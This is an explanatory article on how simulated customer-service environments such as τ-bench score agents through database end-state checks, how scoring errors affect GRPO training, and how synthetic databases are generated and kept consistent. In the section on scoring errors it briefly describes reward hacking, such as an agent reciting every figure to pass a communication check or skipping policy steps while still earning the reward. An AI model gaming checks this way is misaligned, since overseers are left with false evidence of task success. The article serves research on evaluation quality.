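# Synthetic databases and state-based rewards in simulated service environments

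## Simulated service environments and how they reward an agent

A simulated service environment is software in which a language model works as a customer-service agent or office assistant. The model talks to a customer, looks up records, and makes changes such as cancelling an order or issuing a refund. Its tools resemble those of a shop or an airline, but they read and write an invented database. Developers use these environments to test and train models. In training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

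The program therefore needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The agent's own account is unreliable because an agent can write that a refund is on its way without having issued one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight; success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database also works when the same request leads to many different conversations, because the database ends up the same if the agent handles each one correctly.

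Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the founding design, τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark), in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes two environments, an online shop and an airline.

### The parts of an environment

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
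| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The database is a set of JSON files, a plain-text format for structured records. GPT-4 wrote the code that filled them, and the researchers corrected it by hand. The tools are short Python functions, and the same call on the same records always has the same effect. Together, the tools and database form a mock service, a program that imitates a real service using invented data. A write action is a tool call that changes the database, such as booking a flight rather than searching for one. The initial state is the contents of the database when an episode begins, and the end state is its contents when the episode finishes.

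The agent also receives a written policy, which the tools partly enforce. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the call returns an error. The tools don't check other rules, so the agent has to apply them itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. An agent that misreads the allowance leaves a wrong booking in the records, which a check can find, but some other policy breaches leave no trace there.

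A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never receives. This simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the episode by emitting a stop marker. Because the model samples its words, the same instruction can produce a different conversation on each run.

A task pairs that instruction with an answer key. The key lists the reference actions, which are the write actions that the task's author recorded as the correct solution. For some tasks, it also lists information that the agent must pass on. The key is fair only if the instruction allows just one correct outcome, and Yao and colleagues regarded ensuring this as the hard part of writing tasks. If an instruction omits the customer's preferred payment method, for instance, the simulated user may name different cards in different runs, which would lead to different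 databases. They ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity left. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to identify those with suspiciously low success rates.

### The Mei Davis task

One retail task involves a customer named Mei Davis, who is in debt and sad and says little. Her order, #W2890441, includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair.

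| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the simulated user | Ask to return the bottle and to swap the bed and the chair for the cheapest versions, raising both requests together. If only one is possible, take the one that saves more, but find out both savings. |
| Reference action | `return_delivered_order_items`, with order `#W2890441`, item `2366567022` and payment method `credit_card_1061405` |
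| Required outputs | `54.04` and `41.64` |

The task is difficult because the policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Mei Davis therefore cannot both return the bottle and exchange the bed and chair for cheaper versions. The return would refund $54.04, while the exchange would save her $41.64. The agent has to notice the restriction, look up the cheaper versions, do the arithmetic and report both figures. Mei then chooses the return, so the task has a single correct outcome even though she opened with two requests.

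When the conversation ends, the environment computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

Both factors are either 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the end state is identical to the reference end state, which is the database that results from running the reference actions on the initial state. This is a state check, a program that decides success by inspecting the end state, and it is of the strictest kind because the whole database must match. The second factor, r_output, is a communication check. It is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required output as a string of characters. If a task lists no required outputs, r_output is always 1 and the reward depends only on the database.

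For Mei Davis, an agent that returns the bottle and quotes both savings earns 1 × 1 = 1. If it returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04, it earns 1 × 0 = 0. If it quotes both figures correctly but then exchanges the bed and chair, it earns 0 × 1 = 0. Returning the bottle but also changing her address earns 0 too, because the whole database has to match. Lookups and their order don't affect the reward. An agent that completes only part of the task earns 0.

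Later versions have kept this basic design. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still defines success in its airline and retail domains as both a database match and a passed communication check. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announced the March 2026 version, describes a new banking domain where success again depends on correct updates to a simulated database, such as freezing a card or opening a dispute.

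Yao and colleagues caution that, under their formula, r = 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful episode. In their example, an agent issues the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. This violates the policy, but the final database is correct, so the agent receives the full reward. Even the claim that r = 1 is necessary holds only if the instruction permits a single outcome and its writer recorded the right one.

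### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each complete attempt at a task during training is called a rollout. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a typical loop, in which a wrapper program picks a task, sets up the database and gives the agent its first observation. The wrapper then runs the simulated user and updates the database as the agent acts, and passes reward information back to the trainer.

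A single 0 or 1 at the end of a long conversation carries little information. A success on an easy task is unremarkable, and the same score on a hard task may be worth a great deal. Trainers therefore run the same task several times and compare the rollouts with one another. A common method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. It gives each rollout an advantage, a measure of how far its reward R lies above or below those of its group:

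A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose eight agents attempt the Mei Davis task and three earn the reward. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The trainer applies each rollout's value to all the text the model wrote in it, making the text of the three successes more likely and that of the five failures less likely. Because the value is the same throughout a rollout, an unnecessary lookup in a successful one is reinforced as much as the refund that earned the reward.

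Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case for right-or-wrong rewards. With k successes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). A lone success among eight gets +2.65, about twice the advantage of a success in the example above. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens often with easy tasks. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time succeeds in all eight rollouts in 43% of its groups.

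*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to τ-bench itself, training a 32-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with eight rollouts per task and a simulated user. The model had already been warmed up on example conversations. Training on the tasks raised its score from 58.9% to 72.6% on retail and from 36.0% to 46.5% on airline, but these gains are hard to interpret because the model was tested on the same tasks it had trained on. The training did not include the telecom domain of τ²-bench. The warm-up had lowered the model's score there from 24.8% to 19.3%, and the training then raised it to 28.3%.

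They also dropped the communication check from the training reward and kept only task completion, because they found that requiring particular information in the dialogue hindered learning to use the tools. Under this reward, an agent could return Mei Davis's bottle without telling her either figure and still score 1.

### When the score is wrong

A false negative is an episode that the agent completed correctly but the environment scored as a failure. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which a program that compares strings rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key writes the same quantity as a single fraction. In the Mei Davis task, the environment would likewise score an episode as a failure if the agent spelled out both savings in words.

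A false positive is an episode that the environment scored as a success even though the agent did the task wrongly or not at all, as in the return without confirmation.

Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It is a pattern of behaviour that depends on false positives, which can also occur by accident in a single episode. For example, an agent would be hacking the communication check if it recited every price and price difference it could compute so that the required figures were bound to be among them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems and distinguishes reward gaming from a related failure, in which the learner breaks a constraint that the developers believed the environment imposed. In a mock service, this could happen if a refund tool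 accepts a payment it should refuse. Reward hacking also becomes a bigger problem as agents become more capable, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), because they get better at finding subtle flaws.

A scoring error in training changes what the model learns, whereas in a test it shifts a percentage. The size of the effect follows from the advantage formula. Suppose four of the eight Mei Davis rollouts were correct, but the check marked one of them as a failure. With accurate scoring, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of +1. The one marked wrong now has −0.77, so training discourages correct behaviour. False positives do the most damage on hard tasks. If seven rollouts fail and the eighth passes only because of a flaw in the check, the eighth gets the full +2.65. A check that rejects every attempt at a task does less harm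 than either error, because all the rewards in the group are then equal and the model learns nothing from them.

To test how much reward error training can tolerate, Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and reversed all the verdicts in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, average performance stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence intervals leave room for larger losses. Performance held up because reversing a group's scores flips the sign of every advantage in it, so with a fifth of groups reversed, the average update is 60% of its normal size but still in the right direction.

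That result is only partly reassuring for mock services. The experimenters drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong reference action stays wrong and penalises the same correct behaviour on every pass through the data. When they replaced the unit tests with a language model that judged whether the program would pass, the mistakes were no longer random. Peak performance was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge was used in only one training run, but the drop with the smaller judge is large.

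### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same task, which matters to a business with thousands of customers. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others averages 50%, and so does an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that distinguishes them, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For k = 8, the first agent scores 50% and the second 0.4%.

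To estimate it, one runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n recorded ones are all successes. Take a task with six successes in eight attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. Its pass^2 is C(6, 2)/C(8, 2) = 15/28, about 54%, and its pass^4 is 15/70, about 21%. The more familiar pass@k runs in the opposite direction, since it measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; for the same task, pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. That suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card has no use for the agent's other attempts.

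In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 on retail was about 25%. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) reported in *J-tau* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 85% in both domains of the English benchmark. While translating the tasks into Japanese, they also found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, either because no agent could solve them or because the "correct" outcome depended on chance. With scores this high, faulty tasks may account for a good part of the remaining failures.

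## What makes a synthetic database consistent

A database is consistent when its records agree with one another, with the rules of the business and with the task. An inconsistent database can make a task faulty. If two records contradict each other, agents that rely on different records can leave the database in different states, and only one of those states can match the reference end state. A small invented shop with five tables shows what can go wrong.

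| Table | Records |
|---|---|
| Users | Ana, Ben |
| Products | P1 kettle, $40; P2 mug, $8; P3 lamp, $25 |
| Orders | 1001: Ana, ordered 1 May, delivered 4 May, total $56 |
| | 1002: Ana, ordered 10 May, cancelled 11 May, no shipment, total $25 |
| | 1003: Ben, ordered 12 May, delivered 15 May, total $8 |
| Order lines | 1001: one kettle, two mugs; 1002: one lamp; 1003: one mug |
| Payments | 1001: $56 charged; 1002: $25 charged, $25 refunded; 1003: $8 charged |

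On 20 May, Ana asks to return her kettle and mugs for a refund. She doesn't remember any order numbers, and she also wants to be sure that the lamp she cancelled isn't coming. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and the agent enters the refund amount. In the correct end state, order 1001 has the status "returned", the payments table has one new record for a refund of $56, and everything else is unchanged. The reward depends on whether the whole database matches this state.

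Consistency has six layers, and the shop can fail at any of them.

| Layer | What has to hold | A fault in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| References | Every identifier points to a record that exists | The mug line in order 1001 points to product P9, which doesn't exist |
| Derived values | Totals equal the sum of their lines | Order 1001 has a total of $65 |
| Time | Events come in a possible order | Order 1001 has a delivery date of 4 April |
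| Business rules | Statuses fit together | Order 1002 is cancelled but has a shipment scheduled for 22 May |
| Agreement between services | Two services give the same facts about the same event | The confirmation email for Ana's kettle gives the order number as 1003 |
| Task feasibility | The necessary records exist, and the task has the intended number of solutions | Ana has another delivered order, 1004, also for a kettle and two mugs |

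### What each fault does to the reward

With the broken reference, an agent that looks up the mug gets a "product not found" error. It may reasonably pass the case to a human, which leaves the database unchanged and earns 0. The reference actions refund the order by its number without reading the products table, so an agent that does the same earns 1, and training favours skipping the lookup.

The wrong total can produce both a false negative and a false positive. An agent that adds up the lines refunds $56, the amount Ana paid. If the task's generator copied the stored total of $65 into the reference action, this agent scores 0, while one that refunds $65 scores 1. The figures agree in an order that Sierra published from its retail data, where a water bottle at $47.84 and an office chair at $488.81 add up to the $536.65 in the payment record.

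A delivery on 4 April would be 46 days before Ana's request, which is outside the return window. An agent that applies the policy to the record refuses the return. If the task's author meant 4 May, the answer key contains a refund, so the refusal scores 0 and rollouts that ignored the delivery date get the reward.

Because the cancelled lamp still has a scheduled shipment, an agent can lose the reward by being helpful. If it stops the shipment, it changes a record that the reference actions left alone, and the whole-database match fails. It earns the reward if it instead tells Ana that the order is cancelled and nothing will arrive, even though the database still has the lamp leaving on 22 May.

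The wrong order number in the email matters if the agent can also read the shop's sent mail. An agent that starts from the email finds order 1003, which is Ben's, and has to stop if its policy, like that of Sierra's retail domain, forbids helping with another customer's requests. An agent that starts from Ana's profile finds order 1001 and succeeds. A check of the shop's database alone would miss the problem, because the five tables contain no error.

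Developers have two ways to keep records consistent across services. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark with simulated personal apps, generates contacts first, then checks emails and calendar events against them so that the people mentioned exist. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial generator that avoids most such checks. It creates one description of a fictional company, and imitations of 66 business products each derive their own records from it. For example, a sales call appears as a transcript in the imitation call recorder and as an activity in the imitation customer database. The participants and time match because both records come from the same underlying call.

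Whether a task is feasible depends on the request as well as the records. If two orders match Ana's request, there are two reasonable outcomes, but the answer key contains only one. If four of eight rollouts pick order 1001, the order in the key, they get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, although all eight did equally well. If the generator always picks the earliest match, the model can learn to do the same instead of asking Ana which order she means.

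Deleting order 1001 would make the task impossible. *EDGEGEN* (2026) reports that earlier task generators often created such tasks by inventing identifiers or planning tool calls that needed a database state that didn't exist. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every rollout of an impossible task scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, warn that blaming the model for such failures can also penalise valid behaviour. That could happen under a reward with several parts, where some rollouts still earn points on an impossible task.

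Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, test whether a task is feasible by running a program that attempts it. They keep the task only if the success check fails on the untouched database and passes after the program has run. The first condition removes tasks an agent could pass by doing nothing, and the second removes tasks the program can't solve. A task that passes may still be impossible for the agent, because a language model writes the program with the entire database in view and can use an identifier the agent has no way to find.

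A task with one working solution may also have others, so *StateForge* (2026) audits the wording of each task. If a request describes an object by some property, the agent must be able to identify the intended object from that property, using only the request and its tools. Gruenbaum and colleagues apply a similar test to ranked lists. When a question asks for the ten largest contracts, for example, the tenth and eleventh must differ in value.

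### What a database enforces by itself

A relational database stores records in tables and can reject changes that break declared rules. The orders table might begin like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  user_id    TEXT NOT NULL REFERENCES users(user_id),
  ordered    DATE NOT NULL,
  delivered  DATE,
  status     TEXT NOT NULL,
  shipment   TEXT,
  CHECK (delivered >= ordered),
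  CHECK (status <> 'cancelled' OR shipment IS NULL)
);
```

The primary key gives every order a unique number. `REFERENCES` declares a foreign key, which rejects an order whose customer isn't in the users table. The same declaration in the order lines table would reject product P9. A uniqueness constraint could stop two customers from sharing an email address. The two value checks catch the April delivery and the lamp's shipment because each check compares fields within a single row.

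If shipments had their own table, the last check would no longer work, because a value check in the database systems SQLite and PostgreSQL can't query other tables. The $65 total has the same problem, since the prices and quantities are stored elsewhere. A developer can write a trigger, which is code that runs whenever a record changes, or leave the total out of the database and have the tool add up the lines at each lookup. The email and the wording of Ana's request are outside the shop's database, so checking them always takes extra code.

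A foreign key guarantees only that its target exists. If the mug line pointed to the lamp, the database would accept it. *AgentSkiller* (2026) gives the example of a maths teacher assigned to a history course, where both records exist but the pairing makes no sense. By default, SQLite does not check even that the target exists unless a program turns on foreign key enforcement for its connection.

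In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) combine declared rules with extra code. The benchmark imitates three Tencent products, including a music service. They switch on foreign-key checking and fill the tables in order of dependency, with artists before albums and albums before songs. A language model writes the records but can add them only through insertion tools, so the database rejects an album if its artist is not already there. They still run scripts afterwards to repair impossible date orders, wrong counts and mismatched statuses.

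Plain JSON files don't enforce unique identifiers or valid references. The calendar in *Agent-World* (2026) keeps users in one file and 34 meetings in another, with attendees listed by email address. The generator took those addresses from the list of users, but the file format would also accept an address that belongs to nobody. JSON also encourages duplication. In Sierra's retail data, each customer's record lists order numbers and each order names its customer, so the two have to agree. *BehaviorPilot* (2026), which also generates JSON data, has to require separately that identifiers are unique and that references point to existing records.

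Sierra's published code for generating customers can lose records without warning. It builds each user ID from one of 30 first names, one of 30 last names and a four-digit number, which allows 8.1 million combinations. The code doesn't check whether an ID is already in use, so a repeated ID would overwrite the earlier customer, whereas a primary key would raise an error. With 500 customers, the chance of any repeat is about 1.5%. With 10,000, a number Sierra mentions as feasible, about six customers would be lost on average.

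Declared constraints also apply during an episode, when a faulty tool might write a bad record. A script that checks JSON files before the episode protects only the initial state.

### Consistent but unrealistic

A consistent database can still be unrealistic. The five-table shop is consistent, but with two customers and three products it is too small to resemble a real shop. A database can also be unrealistic because it lacks the blanks and duplicates of real records, or because its customers are too similar.

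Small databases are common. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 environments with an average of 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. An agent can read such a table in full and pick out the right row without searching. But *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated personal computers whose contents built up day by day, reaching an average of 171,600 database records on each.

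Tests that use only short tables can miss failures that appear in long ones. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a deployed flight-search agent that had to filter its results, for example to show only afternoon departures. When the language model produced the filtered list itself, it succeeded 75–100% of the time on the smallest tables and almost never beyond about 74 rows. Cutting the same tables to different lengths gave the same pattern, so the cause was size rather than content.

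Small databases can also produce false positives. Suppose a customer asks to cancel all pending orders above $50, and all of her pending orders happen to be above $50. An agent that ignores the $50 condition still passes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found this problem in 6 of 100 sampled database questions, where the data needed changes because wrong queries would otherwise have returned the right answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues guard against it with near misses, which are records that meet all but one of a question's conditions.

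Two experiments measured how extra records affect training. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phone apps from screenshots. Three versions of the apps kept the records each task needed and limited unrelated records to zero, one or two per list. Every model was tested in the full apps. The model trained on full data succeeded in 51.6% of episodes, against 48.0%, 47.3% and 49.7% for the others. Halfway through training, all three had been ahead of it, so short lists seem to make early learning easier but leave the model less prepared for long ones. The final gaps are only 9 to 20 successes out of 465 episodes, but the model trained on full data did better in all three comparisons.

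Szot and colleagues, at Apple, found a similar pattern with tool-using agents. Adding a large batch of irrelevant records to each database helped substantially once there were many training tasks. Reusing a task with different databases also helped only with larger training sets. One database per task worked best up to 512 training examples, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. These models learned by imitating successful attempts, so the numbers may not apply to reinforcement learning.

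The evidence on clean data is less direct. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ambiguous customers and with tools that failed or gave incomplete or misleading replies. On a noisy version of τ²-bench, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% in retail and 38.0% in airline, compared with 31.8% and 32.5% for the same training method without noise. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes large gains under imperfect conditions and no loss on standard tests. But too much noise does harm. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated occasional tool failures during training but did clearly worse when 10% of calls failed.

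All three introduced the noise during the conversation and left the stored records clean. Duplicate customers and misspelt names in the database would plausibly help in the same way, but these experiments don't test this. Such flaws also have to be deliberate. The cancelled lamp with a scheduled shipment would make a good task if the reference actions included stopping the shipment. Gruenbaum and colleagues plant flaws in 3% of records. In the databases they build for specific questions, they keep the flaws out of any column that determines an answer.

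Uniformity comes from how simple generators draw values. Sierra's code picks each customer's city from 20 with equal probability, so Fort Worth gets about as many of the 500 customers as New York. Gruenbaum and colleagues searched 23 synthetic companies from an older version of their generator for such patterns and found them in 55.2% of records. Often every customer had the same number of related records, or events followed one another at equal intervals. Their detector found no such patterns in data from the revised generator, but they had tuned the generator against that detector, and they didn't train an agent on data from either version.

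The effect of uniform data on training therefore remains unmeasured. But if every customer in the shop had exactly one delivered order, an agent could learn to refund the first order it finds, and it would get no practice with customers who have two.

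## How synthetic databases and mock services are generated

A generated environment has five parts: a schema (the tables and their columns), the records that fill it, the tools, the tasks, and a check for each task. Generators differ mainly in which part they make first. Each later part has to fit the ones already made, so the order affects which mismatches are likely. For example, a generator that writes its tasks last can base them on existing records, while one that writes them first has to create every record they mention.

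### A hand-written schema and a sampling program

For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues designed the tables themselves and had GPT-4 write the code that filled them. A program of this kind fills the tables in order of dependency. In a shop, it creates users and products and then draws each order from them:

```python
for i in range(1000):
    user = random.choice(users)
    items = random.sample(products, k=random.randint(1, 5))
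    orders.append({
        "order_id": 1001 + i,
        "user_id": user["user_id"],
        "items": [p["product_id"] for p in items],
        "total": sum(p["price"] for p in items),
    })
```

The program can generate a thousand orders with no more effort than ten. It picks each order's user and products from records it has already made, and adds up the order's lines to get the total. It can also keep dates consistent by drawing an order date and adding a few days to get the delivery date.

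People still write the schema, the policy and the tasks, so τ-bench has only two services and 165 tasks. The program also generates its random records without reference to any task. If a task needs a customer with two delivered orders for the same kettle, its author has to find one in the data or add one by hand.

### Tasks first

Agent World Model (AWM) automates all five parts. Wang and colleagues used it to make the 1,000 environments described in the previous section, which average 129 records across about 18 tables. AWM follows the usual order of software development, starting with what users want to do.

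1. Scenarios. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes and describes further services. One filter keeps services whose users create, read, update and delete records, such as shops and booking sites. It drops those that depend on long texts or search rankings, such as news sites. Another filter removes near-duplicates.
2. Tasks. The model writes ten tasks per scenario, or 10,000 in all. Each must contain every detail the agent needs and be possible through tools alone.
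3. Schema. The model designs an SQLite database with only the tables that the tasks require.
4. Records. The model works out what each task presupposes and writes commands that insert those records. Its instructions call for some records that match a search and others that don't, and for records that the agent can safely delete.
5. Tools. The model first specifies each tool's inputs and outputs, then writes the Python code. In pilot runs, going straight to code often produced inconsistent tools. An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.
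6. Checks. For each task, the model writes a function that compares the database before and after the episode. A judge model then combines the result with the agent's actions to decide the score.

In the five-table shop, Ana's request to return her kettle and mugs would come first. That request requires tables for orders, order lines and payments, an order that arrived less than 30 days ago, and tools to look up the order and issue the refund.

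The pipeline runs the code it generates. If the code crashes, a model summarises the error and the generator tries again with that summary, up to five times. More than 85% of components worked on the first attempt. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments, including $24 for specifying the tools, $14 for the records and $2 for the checks.

This self-correction loop has two weaknesses. It accepts a schema or a set of records if fewer than 10% of the tables or insertions fail, and if none of five attempts meets that threshold, it keeps the best one. A set of 129 records could therefore be accepted with a dozen missing, including one that a task needs. The loop also catches only errors that interrupt the program, so a refund tool that runs without an error but credits the wrong card would pass.

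### Records first, then tasks

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) also begins with tasks, but uses them only to identify kinds of service to simulate. A language model reads existing collections of tool-use tasks and infers what kind of service each task would take place in. After removing duplicates, it plans the data structure, rules and tools for each service and writes them as one Python program.

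Two models then test the program for 100 rounds. One calls the tools with valid and invalid requests, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, the reply and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. Discarding environments that scored below 85% left 191. For each of these, a model creates initial data, then writes a task based on that data and functions that check the end state. Repeating this step gave about 7,000 combinations of data and task. Each environment costs about $1, three quarters of it for testing, and each combination adds six cents.

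The model has the records when it writes a task, so the task can be to cancel an order that exists. But the service is tested before any tasks are written, so it can pass all 100 rounds and still lack a tool that one of its tasks needs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a pipeline in which an agent collects data from the web or generates it, stores it in a database, and writes tools for it. The agent then proposes a simple task along with two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the answer. The solving program can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly. Once that program's answer passes the check, the agent makes the task harder in steps and adds any tools the harder versions need.

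One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Other conditions apply if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan.

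Finally, DeepSeek trained its model on the tasks and kept only those with at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. An impossible task can survive this filter only if the task's check wrongly passes an attempt. The filter also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the model.

### Tool descriptions first

A generator can also start from the documentation of existing tools. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model read the documentation and work out which attributes the database needs, such as an order number and a status. The model can write the tools in Python while the values of these attributes are still blank, because a tool's code depends on the structure of the data, not on particular values.

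AutoForge then chooses the tools for a task by taking random walks through a graph of tools. Two tools are linked if a language model judges that the output of one could serve as input to the other. In a shop, a walk might go from finding a customer by email to reading an order to issuing a refund. The model merges walks to create tasks with several requests and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up prices before a refund.

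The model fills in the database only at this stage, with new values for each task. It writes the customer's request, supplies the arguments for each tool call, and runs the calls to obtain the reference end state. Finally, it trims the request to the information the agent needs. Because the records and the request come from the same plan, they are less likely to contradict each other than if they were made separately.

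Tasks that span several services make this planning harder. *CrossEnv* (2026) plans the initial data and the reference actions together. Any record an action needs must either be in the initial data or come from an earlier action, and any record the agent is supposed to create must be absent from the initial data. For Ana's return, the initial state must contain order 1001 but no refund for it.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, apply the same idea to existing services, the three domains of τ²-bench. They generate a sequence of tools, then the request and the extra records it needs. To test whether the task is solvable, they give an agent the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden. The agent must work out the rest using the tools and the simulated customer, as an agent being evaluated would. Keren and colleagues then add decoys, such as a fully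 booked flight on the customer's route. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82–94% on the original tasks in these domains and 28–61% on the new ones.

In WEFT, Mao and colleagues derive one shared schema from a full set of tool descriptions and write a contract for each tool, stating which records the tool reads, which it changes and what it returns. Tests compare the running tools with their descriptions and check the tools' effects on the data. WEFT fills the initial database in three rounds, first creating the records the task is about, then the relations between services, and then older records and distractors.

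WEFT also continues to repair its environments after agents start using them. One agent examines failed attempts and decides whether the fault lay with the model, the environment, the task or the check, and another revises the faulty part. With the tasks and the number of attempts held fixed, three rounds of repair cut the rate of tool-call errors in the selected training examples by 45.5% and raised scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 points. Faults in generated environments therefore measurably lower benchmark scores, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of faulty data from that of faulty tasks and checks.

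### Recorded tool calls first

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, object that tools derived from an invented database can differ from real ones, so that agents learn an interface nobody uses. They start with more than 200,000 recorded interactions between agents and tools, many of them with real services. Fixed rules link two consecutive calls in three cases:

- the later call uses a value that the earlier one returned;
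- the earlier call changes an object that the later one reads or changes again;
- the earlier call fails and a different tool then succeeds.

A shared value such as "limit=10" doesn't create a link, because it appears in many unrelated calls. Each link's weight is the share of times the first call was directly followed by the second. If a refund comes directly after 50 of the 200 order lookups in the records, the link has a weight of 0.25.

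ToolSpace groups closely linked tools into 804 environments, only 181 of which contain a tool that can change anything. It builds full databases only for those 181, using the method of *Agent-World*, in which an agent gathers data from the web and expands it over several rounds. For services that an agent can only query, such as a list of files, it reconstructs the data from recorded replies. For tools with no stored data, such as web search, it returns the recorded reply. Using recorded replies avoids most of the database work, but they exist only for calls that an earlier agent made.

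To create a task, ToolSpace walks through the graph. At each step, it picks a call from those whose inputs are available, in proportion to the weights, and executes it. If the call fails, it restores the previous state and picks another. One such walk made 28 calls across six environments and backtracked twice. A language model then writes a request that the whole chain of calls would satisfy, without naming any tools. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same stages in the training of a model for scientific work.

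AutoForge links tools that a language model judges to fit together, while ToolSpace takes its links from consecutive tool calls made by agents. In a direct comparison, Dong and colleagues found that links from recorded calls produced clearly better agents than links judged by a model.

### Bugs and blocked tasks

Code that runs can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 sampled environments and compare AWM with EnvScaler. A task is blocked if a fault in the environment prevents the agent from completing it. The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-5.1 and the second from Claude.

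| | AWM | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with a bug | 74% / 83% | 88% / 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 / 2.70 | 1.82 / 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% / 11.5% | 57.1% / 46.8% |

EnvScaler has fewer bugs per environment than AWM, but its programs are only a third as long. Many of AWM's bugs matter only occasionally. In a manual inspection, 44% involved unusual inputs, such as a missing value, and 14% were operations that broke a database constraint. During training, about 4% of episodes ran into an environment error.

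Switching from GPT-5 to a stronger generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't eliminate bugs. At least 99% of the schemas, records and programs it generated ran successfully, but 89% of the environments contained bugs.

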